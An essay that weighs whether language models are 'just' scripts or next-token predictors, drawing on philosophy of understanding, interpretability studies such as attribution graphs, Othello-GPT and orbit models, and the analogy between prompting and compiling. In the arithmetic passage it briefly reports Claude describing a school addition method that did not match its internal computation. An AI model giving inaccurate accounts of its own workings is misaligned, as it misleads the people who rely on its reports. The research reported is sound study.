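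Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025), in *Deflating Deflationism*, start from the opposite assumption, that we should accept appearances unless there is a special reason to distrust them. They quote the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad on a lifelong pen pal. Even without ever seeing the pen pal, we would infer that they had a mind, so it would be arbitrary to deny one to a machine that wrote the same letters.

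There is reason to discount at least some appearances of mind in language models, because developers train the models on vast numbers of texts by people with minds. A pen pal's letters are better evidence of a mind than text from a system trained to continue such letters. Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues also give some weight to people's readiness to describe models in mental terms. But one short video increased that readiness in Chen, Kim and colleagues' experiment, so the readiness seems to be fairly weak evidence.

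A low starting probability seems reasonable to me, but its effect depends on what the sceptic would accept as evidence. Suppose a sceptic thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that a model has some ability, and that a model would pass a certain kind of test 90 per cent of the time if it had the ability and 5 per cent of the time if it didn't. Each pass multiplies the odds by 18, so after two independent passes the probability is about 77 per cent. Searle, however, held that a system could give all the right answers without understanding anything. If right answers are equally likely with or without understanding, no number of passes changes the probability that the system understands.

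Shifting the burden of proof also produces a weaker conclusion than version A's. If nobody has met the burden, we have no good reason yet to say that models understand, but the claim that they understand nothing still needs its own support.

### "Just" machine instructions

People often give that support by describing the model in simpler terms, such as "It's just matrix multiplication" or "It's just a program following instructions." (A matrix is a table of numbers, and multiplying matrices is most of the model's arithmetic.) Millière and Buckner call this the redescription fallacy, the mistake of inferring that a system lacks a capacity merely because one can explain its operations in less abstract terms.

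Their example is a piano, which is a collection of hammers striking strings. It would be silly to conclude from this that a piano can't produce harmony. The same reasoning would imply that brain activity can't produce thought because it consists of nerve cells firing. The person who objected to Halvar Flake's weather comparison made much the same point.

A level of description is the vocabulary we use to describe a system. At one level, the photograph script is a long series of machine instructions. At the level of its algorithm, it opens each file, checks its size and shrinks the large ones. At the level of its task, it gets photographs ready to send. All three descriptions are true. The first doesn't mention photographs, but that isn't evidence that the script can't shrink them.

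A simpler description can support a good argument if there is evidence that a system of that kind can't have the capacity. Given the proof described earlier, "It's just a machine with three states" is an excellent reason to deny that a machine can match brackets to any depth. Version A includes no such evidence, whereas Searle tries to provide it with the Chinese room, so he doesn't commit the fallacy.

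Enthusiasts can make the reverse mistake of inferring that a system has a capacity merely because a mental description fits it. Searle notes that people say a thermostat "perceives" changes in temperature and a door "knows" when to open. These descriptions are convenient, but they don't show that a thermostat has a mind.

### "Just" next-token prediction

The most common claim of this kind is that language models are "just next-token predictors". Models do learn and write by predicting tokens, so the dispute is over whether the word "just" is accurate.

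In *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*, Grzankowski, Downes and Forber (2024) ask why someone who wants the most basic description of a language model should call it a token predictor rather than a number cruncher, since the computer is doing arithmetic. They answer that predicting tokens is the model's function because training adjusts the arithmetic for that purpose. But developers then train the model further to answer questions and give advice, so by the same reasoning it also acquires those functions.

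They compare this with Play-Doh, which began as a wallpaper cleaner. Children started playing with it, and the makers added colours and moulds, so it became a toy. WD-40, in their view, is still a water displacer. It was designed to drive water out of machine parts, and although people often use it as a lubricant, there is little sign that the company has changed it for that use. A language model is more like Play-Doh, because its developers changed it to suit its new uses.

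Their second argument is that the short description of a model as a token predictor leaves some of its behavior unexplained. One model might be trained to answer questions about baseball and another to give baking advice. Both predict tokens, but that doesn't explain why the first is good on pitchers of the 1970s and poor on whisking an egg. The explanation has to include the connections among tokens that each model has learned. They compare this to biology, where looking only at genes leaves out how organisms develop and compete.

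These are good arguments against the word "just", but they don't show that models understand, and Grzankowski, Downes and Forber leave open whether models grasp meaning. A printed guidebook also has a function, which is to give advice, but it doesn't understand that advice. Calling guidebooks "paper" also doesn't explain why one covers Rome and another covers Oslo.

Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues give the sceptic a clearer test. To show that a mental explanation is unnecessary, the sceptic must offer a better explanation that competes with it, meaning that accepting one requires rejecting the other.

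"It predicts the next token" and "it reasons" can often both be true of a language model. Predicting what follows "2 + 2 =" is an arithmetic task, and predicting the end of "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is" is a logical one. A system might predict these tokens by reasoning or by some simpler method, and "it predicts the next token" would be true either way. Because that description fits any output, it doesn't help us forecast which tasks a model will fail. The claim that a model reasons about what other people believe does let us make forecasts, and some of them could turn out to be wrong.

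They acknowledge one important case in which the explanations do compete. Training texts contain many descriptions of pain, joy and other experiences, which plausibly fully explains why models can produce such descriptions. A model's statement that it is conscious is therefore poor evidence that it is. They don't claim to have refuted the sceptic in general, and they recommend much more caution about consciousness than about beliefs or knowledge.

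### Models and the systems around them

Lin argues that calling a language model "just autocomplete" confuses the aim of its early training with what the finished system can do. Lin counts this among six misconceptions about language models, each of which, in Lin's view, contains some truth but confuses two things. The others are that models only give the average of the internet, that they only copy their training data, that they remember everything about a user or nothing, that later training is a removable filter on a neutral core, and that they either think like humans or understand nothing.

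Lin's example is GeneGPT, which lets a language model look things up in American genetics databases. It scored 0.83 on a set of genetics questions, while models without such tools scored between 0.00 and 0.44. This difference is a good reason to specify the tools when we say what a system can do, as we would specify the shell when we talk about a script. It is weaker evidence about understanding, because a bash script can also look up the right answer.

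On the last misconception, Lin accepts that models show substantial functional understanding in limited areas but denies that they understand as humans do, because they lack a body and continuous learning, among other things. This seems a sensible use of the word "understanding", although it wouldn't satisfy Searle, who would say that models understand only in the figurative sense in which the thermostat perceives.

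### Evidence that would help the sceptic

Version A can fail even if its conclusion is true. Refuting the comparison removes one reason to think that models understand nothing, but gives no reason to think that they understand something.

A sceptic could make a better case from the models' mistakes. Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues discuss an old riddle in which a father dies in a car crash and his injured son is taken to hospital, where the surgeon says, "That boy is my son!" The traditional answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother. Models kept giving this answer to altered versions in which the mother had died or which stressed that the surgeon was a man. This looks more like recalling a familiar answer than following the story.

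One such mistake isn't decisive, because people make similar ones. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, many people say two, without noticing that the Ark was Noah's. Mistakes across many versions of a task would be stronger evidence, especially if the model failed whenever a familiar answer no longer applied.

To test the model on the photograph job, we could rename the folder, change the file formats, or add a picture that the owner clearly wouldn't want shrunk, and see whether the model still does the job correctly. On the ability account, consistent success would count as understanding. On the process account, we would also need to look inside the model to learn how it produced its commands. Searle would accept neither kind of evidence as proof of understanding, but he would say the same about any program, even one very unlike a bash script.

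## What tests of inner workings show about scripts and models

We can test whether a language model resembles a script by giving both the same question and comparing how they reach the answer. Researchers have closely studied the question "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" Dallas is in Texas, and the capital of Texas is Austin.

A script could answer this in at least two ways. An answer-list script stores the answer for every city, such as Austin for Dallas and Tallahassee for Miami. A two-table script stores each city's state in one table and each state's capital in another. It looks up Dallas in the first table, puts "Texas" in a variable, and then looks up Texas in the second.

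Both scripts and a language model output "Austin", so we can't tell from the answer which method the model uses. But if we pause the two-table script after its first lookup and replace "Texas" with "California", it outputs "Sacramento", even though the question still mentions Dallas. The answer-list script has no intermediate step where we could make such a change.

| | Answer-list script | Two-table script | Language model |
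|---|---|---|---|
| Reply to the Dallas question | Austin | Austin | Austin |
| Intermediate state | none | "Texas" in a variable | a pattern of activity for Texas |
| Reply after a swap of Texas for California | no swap possible | Sacramento | Sacramento |

### Finding Texas in a language model

The last column took much more work than the other two. A programmer can find the script's variable by reading the script, but a language model has no line of code that assigns Texas to a variable. Its developers don't write its methods, and Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) states that they don't understand how it does most of what it does.

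A language model calculates in layers, each of which takes a long list of numbers, changes it, and passes it on. Researchers look for features, which are patterns in these numbers that tend to appear with a recognisable concept, such as Texas. Ameisen and colleagues' *Circuit Tracing* (2025) describes how researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, trace the connections between features. They build a replacement model, in which components that are easier to interpret imitate parts of the original, and map which features affect which others. They call this map an attribution graph.

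*Ordinary LLMs Implicitly Take Reasoning Steps* reports that the graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku on the Dallas question showed the model getting from Dallas to Texas. Texas and a "say a capital" feature then led to Austin.

An attribution graph describes an imitation of the model, so the researchers also altered the model itself. When they replaced its internal pattern for Texas with the one for California, it answered "Sacramento". When they replaced its pattern for "antonym" with the one for "synonym", it completed "the opposite of small is" with "little".

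*ADAG* (2026), which tries to automate this kind of analysis, notes that other researchers found very similar steps in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a model from Meta. The result is therefore less likely to be a quirk of Claude. But people interpreted all of these graphs by hand, and they may have seen what they expected to see. Anthropic's researchers also estimated that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, so we shouldn't assume that the model handles every question as neatly as this one.

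The test distinguishes looking up a whole answer from composing one out of parts, so the model's passing it is good evidence that the model doesn't answer this question as Block's machine would. But the two-table script also passes, and nobody thinks that script understands what Texas is. The result is no evidence against Searle, because his argument also covers programs that compose answers.

The same is true of more impressive examples. Anthropic's researchers told Claude 3.5 Haiku about a woman who was 30 weeks pregnant, with severe pain in the upper right abdomen, a mild headache and nausea, and asked which other symptom to check for. It suggested visual disturbances. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) argues from the attribution graph that Claude reached this answer in a more "understanding-like" way, through a diagnosis rather than a superficial association between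 the words. When the researchers suppressed the leading diagnosis, pre-eclampsia, the model suggested decreased appetite instead, which fits its second choice, a disorder of the bile system. Going through a diagnosis is a different method from associating words, but a script with one table from symptoms to diagnoses and another from diagnoses back to symptoms could do the same for the cases in its tables.

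### Swapping a spider for an ant

A few examples can't show how often models work this way. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) ran the test on larger sets of questions and newer Claude models. They also used a different method to find the intermediate state.

They began by measuring how a small change to the model's numbers halfway through usually affects what it says. If h is the list of numbers at some layer and h_final is the list from which the model computes its next token, they calculate

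J = the average of ∂h_final / ∂h

over a thousand prompts, counting effects on later words as well as the next one. From J they get a direction for each token in the model's vocabulary. Moving h in the "spider" direction makes the model more likely to say "spider" at some point, though not necessarily now. They call this tool the Jacobian lens.

One of their prompts was "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. The researchers then swapped the amounts of "spider" and "ant" in h. For example, if h measured 5 in the spider direction and 1 in the ant direction, they would change these to 1 and 5 and leave the rest of h unchanged. The model's answer changed from 8 to 6.

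On 50 questions of this kind, the swap produced the matching new answer in 54 per cent of trials with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70 per cent with both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. In a two-table script, the swap would work every time. Some of the failures probably come from the method, since the lens covers only concepts that have single-token names. Others could have occurred because the model had stored the whole answer. A model could use an answer list for common questions and composition for rare ones.

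The swap might also have worked because the "ant" direction contains a little of "6", in which case the researchers were inserting the answer itself. To check this, they compared swapping the animals with swapping the numbers at different depths in the network. Swapping the animals took effect earlier, by a median of about 17 per cent of the network's depth, so the model seems to identify the animal first and use it to compute the number.

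Other lookups in the two-table script can use the same variable. Once the variable contains "Texas", the script can find the governor or the state flower as easily as the capital. Gurnee and colleagues tested for this property by swapping France for China in questions about the country's capital, language and continent, and each answer changed to the one for China. Over 192 trials with countries, months, animals and numbers, the swap worked 76 times, or 101 times at double strength. It worked best for countries and badly for numbers.

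Another experiment found a difference between the model and the unreliable two-table script it has resembled so far. The researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 a passage in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" inside the model. When asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the model answered Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. When asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. The results were similar for eight passages. The model seems to have separate routes for answering questions about a language and for writing in it, whereas everything in the script that depends on the state reads the same variable.

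Removing the strongest of these word directions also affected some tasks more than others. The model could still classify sentiment and answer multiple-choice questions about facts, but its accuracy on the two-step questions fell almost to zero. Its accuracy on mathematical problems fell less when it wrote out its working, presumably because it could then read the intermediate results.

Gurnee and colleagues note that the lens can show that "spider", "legs" and "eight" are all present without showing how the model connects them. They also can't make sense of some of its readings or predict which tasks will depend on these directions. Most of the evidence comes from a company studying its own models, though Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model.

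### Planning a rhyme

The phrase "next-token predictor" can suggest that a model chooses each word without regard to what comes later. Rhyming verse is a good test of this, because a poet who reaches the end of a line without a rhyme in mind is often stuck.

In 2025 Anthropic's researchers studied Claude as it wrote a line to rhyme with "grab it". TIME's *How This Tool Could Decode AI’s Inner Mysteries* reports that "rabbit" was already active in the model before it began writing the line. When the researchers removed "rabbit", the model ended the line with "habit", according to THE Journal's *AI 'Microscope' Reveals the Hidden Mechanics of LLM Thought* (2025).

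This leaves open whether the plan affects the rest of the line or only its last word. In an example from Gurnee and colleagues, after "The soldier marched into the night," the model planned to end on "fight" and wrote "Prepared to face the coming fight." When they replaced "fight" with "light" in the plan, it wrote "morning light." The word before the rhyme also changed, so the model was choosing earlier words to suit the planned ending.

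This is strong evidence that the model sometimes considers more than the next word, but weak evidence of understanding. A script could pick a rhyme from a dictionary and then look for a line to fit it. Its poems would be bad, but it would be planning in the same limited sense.

### Othello-GPT

Composition and planning concern how a system gets from one step to the next. Researchers have also tested whether a system has an internal model of its subject, meaning an internal state that tracks the things its inputs are about. The best-known early experiment used the board game Othello, in which players take turns placing discs on 64 squares and flip each other's discs.

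In 2023 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small network, Othello-GPT, to predict the next move in Othello from lists of moves, without showing it a board or telling it the rules. They then trained a second, simple network, called a probe, to read the state of each square from Othello-GPT's internal numbers, which it did quite accurately. When they edited those numbers to represent a different board, the predicted moves changed to fit. Neel Nanda and colleagues later found that the board was easier to read if the probe looked for "mine" and "yours" instead of "black" and "white".

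Many people took this as proof that predicting sequences can produce a model of the thing behind them. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, doubt that a probe is enough to show this. A probe may be able to read several descriptions of a game from the same numbers without showing which one the network uses. They suggest testing how a network learns a new task from a few examples. If it represents the game in terms of the board, it should treat two lists of moves that lead to the same board the same way in the new task.

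Researchers trained five types of network on Othello games, then gave each one many small tasks based on the board. A consistency score of 1 means that a network always treats identical boards alike, and 0 means that it does no better than chance. The transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, scored 0.703, compared with 0.708 for a transformer not trained on any games. Training on games made the other four types more consistent, but it made all five worse at telling different boards apart.

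Vafa and colleagues have a plausible explanation. Two different boards can allow exactly the same moves, so training a network only to produce legal moves does little to make it distinguish them. When they then trained such a network to draw the board, the boards it drew were often wrong but still allowed the right moves. The network had kept about as much information about the board as its original task required.

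These results are compatible with Li and colleagues' finding that changing the network's internal board affects its moves. A network can use a partial board to choose moves without relying on a full one when it learns something else. So I think it is better to ask what the network's model of the game includes and which tasks the network uses it for than simply whether it has one.

### Orbits without gravity

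Vafa and colleagues' other main experiment tests whether a network that learns to predict orbits has found anything like Isaac Newton's law of gravity. Before Newton, Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which was enough to predict where they would be. Newton's law explained the ellipses and also applied to falling apples and tides.

They simulated 10 million sequences of planetary positions and trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict the next position. It did this extremely well on solar systems it hadn't seen, with an R² above 0.9999. (R² is the share of the variation that the predictions account for, so 1 is perfect.)

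They then gave it a little extra training to predict the force on each planet, using 1 per cent of the true forces in our own solar system. Newton's law says that

F ∝ m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the two bodies and r is the distance between them. If the network had been using anything equivalent, a few examples should have been enough. Instead, its forces were poor. Vafa and colleagues also trained it on force magnitudes from thousands of simulated solar systems and had a program search for a formula that fitted its predictions. They repeated the search on five samples and got five different formulas, including

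F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁))

which ignores distance altogether. A simple method with access to the true masses, positions and velocities recovered the right law, so the task itself was possible.

These formulas show that the network made excellent predictions without having a usable version of Newton's law. They should not be read as the network's theories of gravity, because a program that searches for a formula will return one even if the predictions it has to fit are inconsistent.

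Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, reply that the design of the experiment made the law unnecessarily hard to find. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated each bin as a separate token, so the network had to learn from scratch which bins were near each other. It learned this imperfectly, and Liu and colleagues could recover the true coordinates from its tokens with an R² of only about 0.86. Because the law depends on distance, an inaccurate representation of distance would make it very hard to discover.

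The researchers therefore used ordinary numbers for the coordinates and added noise during training so that small errors wouldn't build up. When the network was given 100 earlier positions, it still didn't learn Newton's law. It learned something closer to Kepler's account. The researchers could read the measurements of the ellipse from its internal numbers with an R² of about 0.998, but the force with only about 0.9. When the network was given just two positions, the result reversed, with an R² of about 0.999 for the force and about 0.9 for the ellipse.

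A little arithmetic shows why two positions might have this effect. If nothing pulled on the planet, it would keep moving in a straight line, so its next position would be twice the current one minus the previous one. Gravity adds a correction:

next ≈ 2 × current − previous + acceleration × (time step)²

Suppose a planet is circling the sun at a distance of 1, in units where its acceleration is also 1, and the time step is 0.2. It is now at (1, 0) and was previously at (0.980, −0.199). Continuing in a straight line would take it to (1.020, 0.199), which is too far from the sun. The acceleration shifts this by 1 × 0.2² = 0.04 towards the sun, giving the planet's actual next position, (0.980, 0.199). A network given only two positions needs the acceleration or something equivalent to predict the next one, but a network given 100 can fit an ellipse and continue the curve.

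The network that saw more positions also made better predictions, because fitting a whole curve is less sensitive to noise. But its account was the less fundamental one, so anyone using the scores in this experiment to tell which network had found the force would have picked the wrong one.

This is a good reply to the claim that transformers can't represent Newtonian forces, but it doesn't fully answer Vafa and colleagues. Liu and colleagues used probes, which Vafa and colleagues distrust, and acknowledge that a researcher using a probe has to know in advance what to look for. Their simulated suns also all had the same mass, so the network never had to learn how mass affects the force. And they had to help the network substantially by telling it, in effect, that only the recent past matters.

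Neither experiment's results apply directly to commercial language models, because these networks were trained only on coordinates, while a language model is trained on many textbooks that state Newton's law. Researchers could use the same method to test whether a language model actually uses the law when a problem doesn't mention gravity.

### Arithmetic and unfamiliar alphabets

A language model that reliably gets the right answer may still use a very different method from the one in a textbook. Vafa and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Nikankin and colleagues, which found that a language model did arithmetic using a "bag of heuristics", a collection of partial rules, instead of one general procedure. Another study reached a similar conclusion about a network trained on Othello.

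Anthropic's 2025 work on addition shows how partial rules can combine. One path in Claude estimated the size of the sum while another worked out its last digit. For 47 + 38, an estimate between 81 and 90 and a last digit of 5 leave only 85. When the researchers asked Claude how it had added two numbers, it described the school method of carrying the one. This explanation didn't match its actual method, which is a good reason to look inside a model instead of asking it how it works.

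A method like this gives the right answer every time if its estimate is always close enough. It starts to give wrong answers when the numbers get larger than those in training and the estimate becomes too loose, whereas a script that carries digits works for numbers of any length.

Models can also apply partial rules in a sensible order. Gurnee and colleagues gave Opus 4.5 the sum (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, and the lens showed 21, then 42, then 49 as the calculation moved through the layers. The model went through the steps in the right order, even if it used some mixture of estimates and remembered facts for each step.

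If models learn only partial rules, we would expect them to fail on unfamiliar versions of familiar problems. Science News' *Why large language models aren’t headed toward humanlike understanding* describes a study by Melanie Mitchell and Martha Lewis that looked for such failures. Asked what ijkl should become if abcd becomes abce, people and GPT models both say ijkm. The researchers then changed the alphabet, for instance by exchanging b and u, so that b comes after t and qrst should become qrsb. People still did well, but the GPT models did worse.

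Mitchell concludes that such models don't understand the world as people do, because she thinks the core of understanding is reliably doing the right thing in new situations. Her view is a version of the ability account, and the study is fair evidence under that account. But the models she and Lewis tested are now several generations old, so anyone who wants to use the result against current models would have to rerun the test.

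A few lines of Bash that read whatever alphabet they are given and replace the last letter with the next one would get all of these simple examples right, so passing the test is not enough to show understanding. The test is informative about a system that is supposed to handle many kinds of problem and has to work out for itself what this one requires.

### Capability, internal models and understanding

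Arguments about scripts and models often go wrong because people use evidence for one conclusion to support another. These arguments involve at least three conclusions: that a system can do certain tasks, that it has an internal model of some subject, and that it understands in a stronger sense than either of these implies.

To establish a system's capability, we only have to give it the tasks and count how many it completes. OpenAI's figure for the share of short research tasks that its agents complete, mentioned earlier, is a claim about capability. One can dispute the choice of tasks, but the figure doesn't depend on a comparison with scripts. To make that comparison, someone could try to write a script that does the same tasks, and the number it completed would be more informative than any analogy.

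Evidence about internal models is harder to get and tends to be narrower. The swaps support the claim that Claude has an internal state for Texas or for spiders that it can use when answering certain questions. The orbit experiments show that predicting well doesn't prove that a system has a model of the causes. Anyone who says that a language model "has a world model" should therefore specify what the world model represents and what the language model can use it for.

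Even a good internal model wouldn't distinguish language models from scripts. In *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, Søgaard (2025) describes a world model as something we could draw as a network of concepts, with wide coverage and relations that people can recognise. He allows that a database can be one, such as WordNet, which records facts such as that a car is a kind of vehicle. Our two-table script falls short of his definition because it covers only cities and states, not because it is a script, and a script with access to a large enough database might qualify.

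Søgaard distinguishes inferential semantics, which concerns how expressions relate to each other, from referential semantics, which concerns how they relate to the world. Knowing that someone who buys a car has bought a vehicle is inferential, while connecting the word "Dallas" to the actual city in Texas is referential. He thinks that a world model is enough for the inferential kind, and that language models have it.

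Søgaard also thinks the models have at least a weak form of the referential kind. Models trained on different languages arrange their words in similar patterns, so researchers can match "dog" with "Hund" by comparing the patterns, without a dictionary. He argues that this wouldn't be possible if the models had learned only how words relate to other words. A sceptic could reply that two models can share a pattern without the words in either one referring to anything in the world. Søgaard himself distinguishes reference to some representation of the world from reference to the world itself.

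Whether Claude is conscious is a separate question. Gurnee and colleagues take the idea of a "global workspace" from a neuroscientific theory that information becomes consciously accessible when many processes in the brain can use it. Dehaene and Naccache, neuroscientists who helped develop that theory, explain in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026) that the Anthropic team revised its report partly in response to their queries. The report takes no position on whether there is anything it is like to be Claude, and Hugging Face's explainer also concludes that the work doesn't show whether Claude has subjective experiences.

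On some accounts of meaning, such experiments cannot settle the question. A few philosophers hold that a model's words refer to things only if people have given it feedback in conversation, because that makes it part of a community of speakers. Søgaard objects that if a model's answers were already good enough, feedback might leave its numbers unchanged. The model would then be identical to a copy that never received feedback, yet "Dallas" would refer to something only when the first model used it, which he finds absurd. A defender could answer that a genuine banknote and a perfect forgery also differ only in their history. If the defender is right, every swap and probe would give the same result on both models, and we would have to look up how each was trained.

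## Is prompting to Python what Python is to assembly language?

Some programmers claim that prompting is to Python what Python is to assembly language, which would make English the next programming language. Prompting here means asking a language model for a program in ordinary words. Assembly language is a written form of a processor's instructions, with roughly one instruction to a line. Python is a high-level language, in which one line can do the work of dozens of instructions. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, gave the idea its best-known slogan in January 2023, when he called English the hottest new programming language.

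In *Metaphors for thinking about LLMs*, Haldar suggests thinking of a language model as a compiler, a program that translates code from one language into another. He cites a speculative paper that groups programming languages into generations: assembly replaced punch cards, high-level languages replaced assembly, and ordinary language may now replace high-level languages.

### What each step lets programmers leave out

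The comparison is strongest in one respect, which is that both the step from assembly to Python and the step from Python to prompting let programmers say more about what they want and less about how to get it. Suppose a shop owner wants to add up the prices of everything she sold last week. In assembly, she has to set a total to zero, fetch the first price from memory, add it, move to the next address, check whether any prices remain, and jump back if they do. In Python, she can write `sum(prices)`. With a language model, she can ask for last week's total without saying where the prices are.

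*Can chatbots craft correct code?*, published in December 2025 by the software security company Trail of Bits, describes a conference in New York where several people used this comparison to predict that developers would soon never need to look at code. They argued that some programmers had also resisted C, a high-level language that became popular about forty years ago, because it gave them less control than assembly. That resistance is weak evidence for their prediction, since people resist bad ideas too. The prediction itself deserves more attention, and whether it holds depends on why programmers stopped reading assembly.

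C's higher level of abstraction wasn't enough by itself to let programmers stop reading assembly code. Loukides (2024), in *Can Language Models Replace Compilers?*, recalls that early compilers had bugs and that every vendor's compiler had its own quirks, so programmers still read the assembly code to find out why a program didn't work. Today, if a C program does something unexpected, the programmer is much more likely to have misunderstood the language than to have found a compiler bug. In the compiler case, then, programmers can leave the generated code unread when the translation is reliable, and the argument about prompting holds only if models translate prompts into Python just as reliably.

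### What a compiler does

C is an easier example than Python, which usually runs through an interpreter, a program that carries out code without producing a separate file of machine instructions. Suppose a C program contains this line:

`total = price * (2 + 1);`

The compiler first splits the line into its parts and builds a tree that records their structure. The brackets put the addition inside the multiplication. If the programmer has left out a bracket, or if `price` is something that can't be multiplied, the compiler reports an error and stops. Next, it translates the tree into an intermediate form and improves it where it can, here by replacing 2 + 1 with 3 so the finished program doesn't have to do the addition. Finally, it chooses instructions for a particular processor. These might load the price, multiply it by 3 and store the result.

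The finished instructions contain no addition, so the compiler hasn't kept every detail of the source. What it has to keep is the program's meaning. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011), in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, define the meaning of a C program as the sequence of side effects it performs, such as printing a number. A compiler that keeps this meaning has the property of semantic preservation: every behaviour of the compiled program is one that the source program allows. In symbols, for a source program S and a compiled program C:

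if compile(S) = C, then behaviour(C) ∈ allowed(S)

According to CompCert's *Context and motivations*, the CompCert project has proved a theorem of this form for its C compiler, using proof-checking software.

The definition refers to a set of allowed behaviours because the C standard doesn't fix every detail of what a program does. In `add(left(), right())`, either `left` or `right` may run first, so if `left` prints L and `right` prints R, the program may print LR or RL. Yang and colleagues count 52 such unspecified behaviours in the 1999 standard. They also count 191 undefined behaviours, after which a program has no meaning and its compiled version may do anything. One example is adding 1 to the largest whole number that a variable can hold.

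A correct compiler therefore doesn't have to be deterministic, meaning that it always gives the same output for the same input. If it chose randomly between LR and RL, it would still preserve the meaning of every program. A deterministic compiler can also be wrong, for example by turning 2 + 1 into 4 every time.

To apply the definition to prompting, we need something to serve as S. A published standard defines what a C program may do, but nobody has published one for "Show me last week's takings." Critics of the comparison say that a model's output is random, that an English request leaves too much open, and that a model's mistakes have no limit. They often treat these as one objection, although solving one problem can leave the other two unsolved.

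### Random output

*LLMs Are Not a Higher Level of Abstraction* (lelanthran, 2026) states the objection about randomness in terms of functions. Each earlier step up in abstraction was a function, f(x) → y, so the same source always gave the same result, whereas a language model gives only a probability of getting y. Fowler makes the same contrast from experience in *LLMs bring a new nature of abstraction*, saying that he could compile a Fortran function a hundred times and get exactly the same bugs each time.

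Part of the randomness is optional. The software that runs a model has a setting called temperature, which controls how much chance enters the choice of each token. At temperature 0, the software always picks the most probable token, which should make the output identical every time, but in practice it still varies. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from September 2025, reports that a large open model given the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 produced 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, then differed on Feynman's birthplace, which 992 gave as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

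The cause is rounding. Computers keep only a limited number of digits, so the order of a calculation can change its result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, because the 0.1 is rounded away when it is added to 10²⁰, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. A server handles several people's requests together, and the number of requests affects how it splits up its additions, so a person's answer can depend on how busy the server is. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that the number and version of the processors can also change the answers.

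Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the relevant calculations so that the order of additions no longer depended on the number of requests, and all 1,000 answers came out the same. The deterministic version was slower, taking 42 seconds in a speed test with a smaller model, compared with 26 seconds for the usual software. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes adding the method to SGLang, a widely used program for running models.

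So randomness in language models does not make the comparison fail. Loukides objects that a temperature of 0 helps only while the prompt and the model stay the same, and both change often. But compilers change too, and a new version may well produce different instructions from the same source. Programmers rarely mind, because the new instructions still have to do what the source specifies. If a new model writes a different program from the same prompt, there is no equally clear standard for both programs to meet.

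In *But LLMs are not deterministic!*, Haldar replies that he was comparing levels of abstraction and never claimed that models share every property of compilers. He adds that engineers have always built reliable systems from unreliable parts. For instance, a computer runs parallel tasks in an unpredictable order, but programmers coordinate the tasks so that the result is the same. He would treat models similarly, with detailed specifications, tests, and feedback when the tests fail.

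This is a good answer to the complaint about randomness. But engineers can hide the unpredictable order of parallel tasks only because they know what the result should be. For a prompt, that knowledge has to come from Haldar's specifications and tests, so his answer works only if somebody writes them.

### Missing specification

The shop owner's request shows why that is difficult. When she wrote `sum(prices)`, she left out the memory addresses and the order of the steps, neither of which could change the total. When she asks for last week's takings, she doesn't specify whether refunds count, whether the week starts on Sunday or Monday, or whether to include tax, and each of these can change the answer. A deterministic model would fill in these details the same way every time, but they could still be wrong.

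Trail of Bits gives a similar example from programming. A request to "add error handling to this function" could mean catching errors, checking the inputs, returning error codes or keeping a log. The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra made the general argument decades before language models existed, in a note on the foolishness of "natural language programming". He regarded formal notation as a help rather than a burden because it rules out nonsense that people can easily write in ordinary language without noticing.

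An enthusiast can answer that high-level languages also leave some details unspecified. In a forum discussion of lelanthran's essay, one commenter described a Python-like command that shows a message with two buttons. The programmer chooses the message and the buttons but not their position, style or exact wording. On this view, someone who asks a model for a message box is just giving up more of the same control.

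That is true of the command, but its documentation specifies what is guaranteed, so a programmer can rely on that and treat the rest as open. The C standard likewise identifies the behaviours it leaves unspecified. A prompt has no such boundary. If the model leaves out refunds, the shop owner may consider that an acceptable choice or a mistake, and she may not know which until she sees the total.

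Even C can't express everything a programmer might want. Encryption code should take the same time to run whatever the secret key is, because otherwise an attacker can work out the key from the timing. The C standard doesn't treat running time as part of a program's meaning, so a compiler can preserve the meaning and still make the code unsafe. Trail of Bits has developed compiler extensions to address this. So there is a gap between what people say and what they want at both steps, but it is far wider between prompt and code than between code and assembly.

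Trail of Bits' main test of models is better evidence for this gap than for bad translation. Trail of Bits asked three leading models to translate a C function that adds 1 to a whole number, and all three wrote the same obvious Python function. Trail of Bits objects that the meaning has changed, because C's whole numbers have a maximum and Python's don't. On a typical computer, the C function's behavior is undefined for 2,147,483,647, while the Python function returns 2,147,483,648.

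The translation is still correct by the definition of semantic preservation. The two functions agree for every number except the largest, and for that one C allows any behaviour, including Python's. Trail of Bits points out that the original programmer may have relied on what a particular compiler did with the largest number. In that case, the C code never specified part of what the programmer needed, and a perfect compiler could have lost it too.

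People can reduce the gap by writing longer and more careful prompts. Loukides expects them to develop stylised forms of English with fewer ambiguities. COBOL, a language from 1959, was an earlier attempt to make programming as simple as writing English. As such a dialect specifies the result more exactly, it becomes more like a programming language and saves its users less work.

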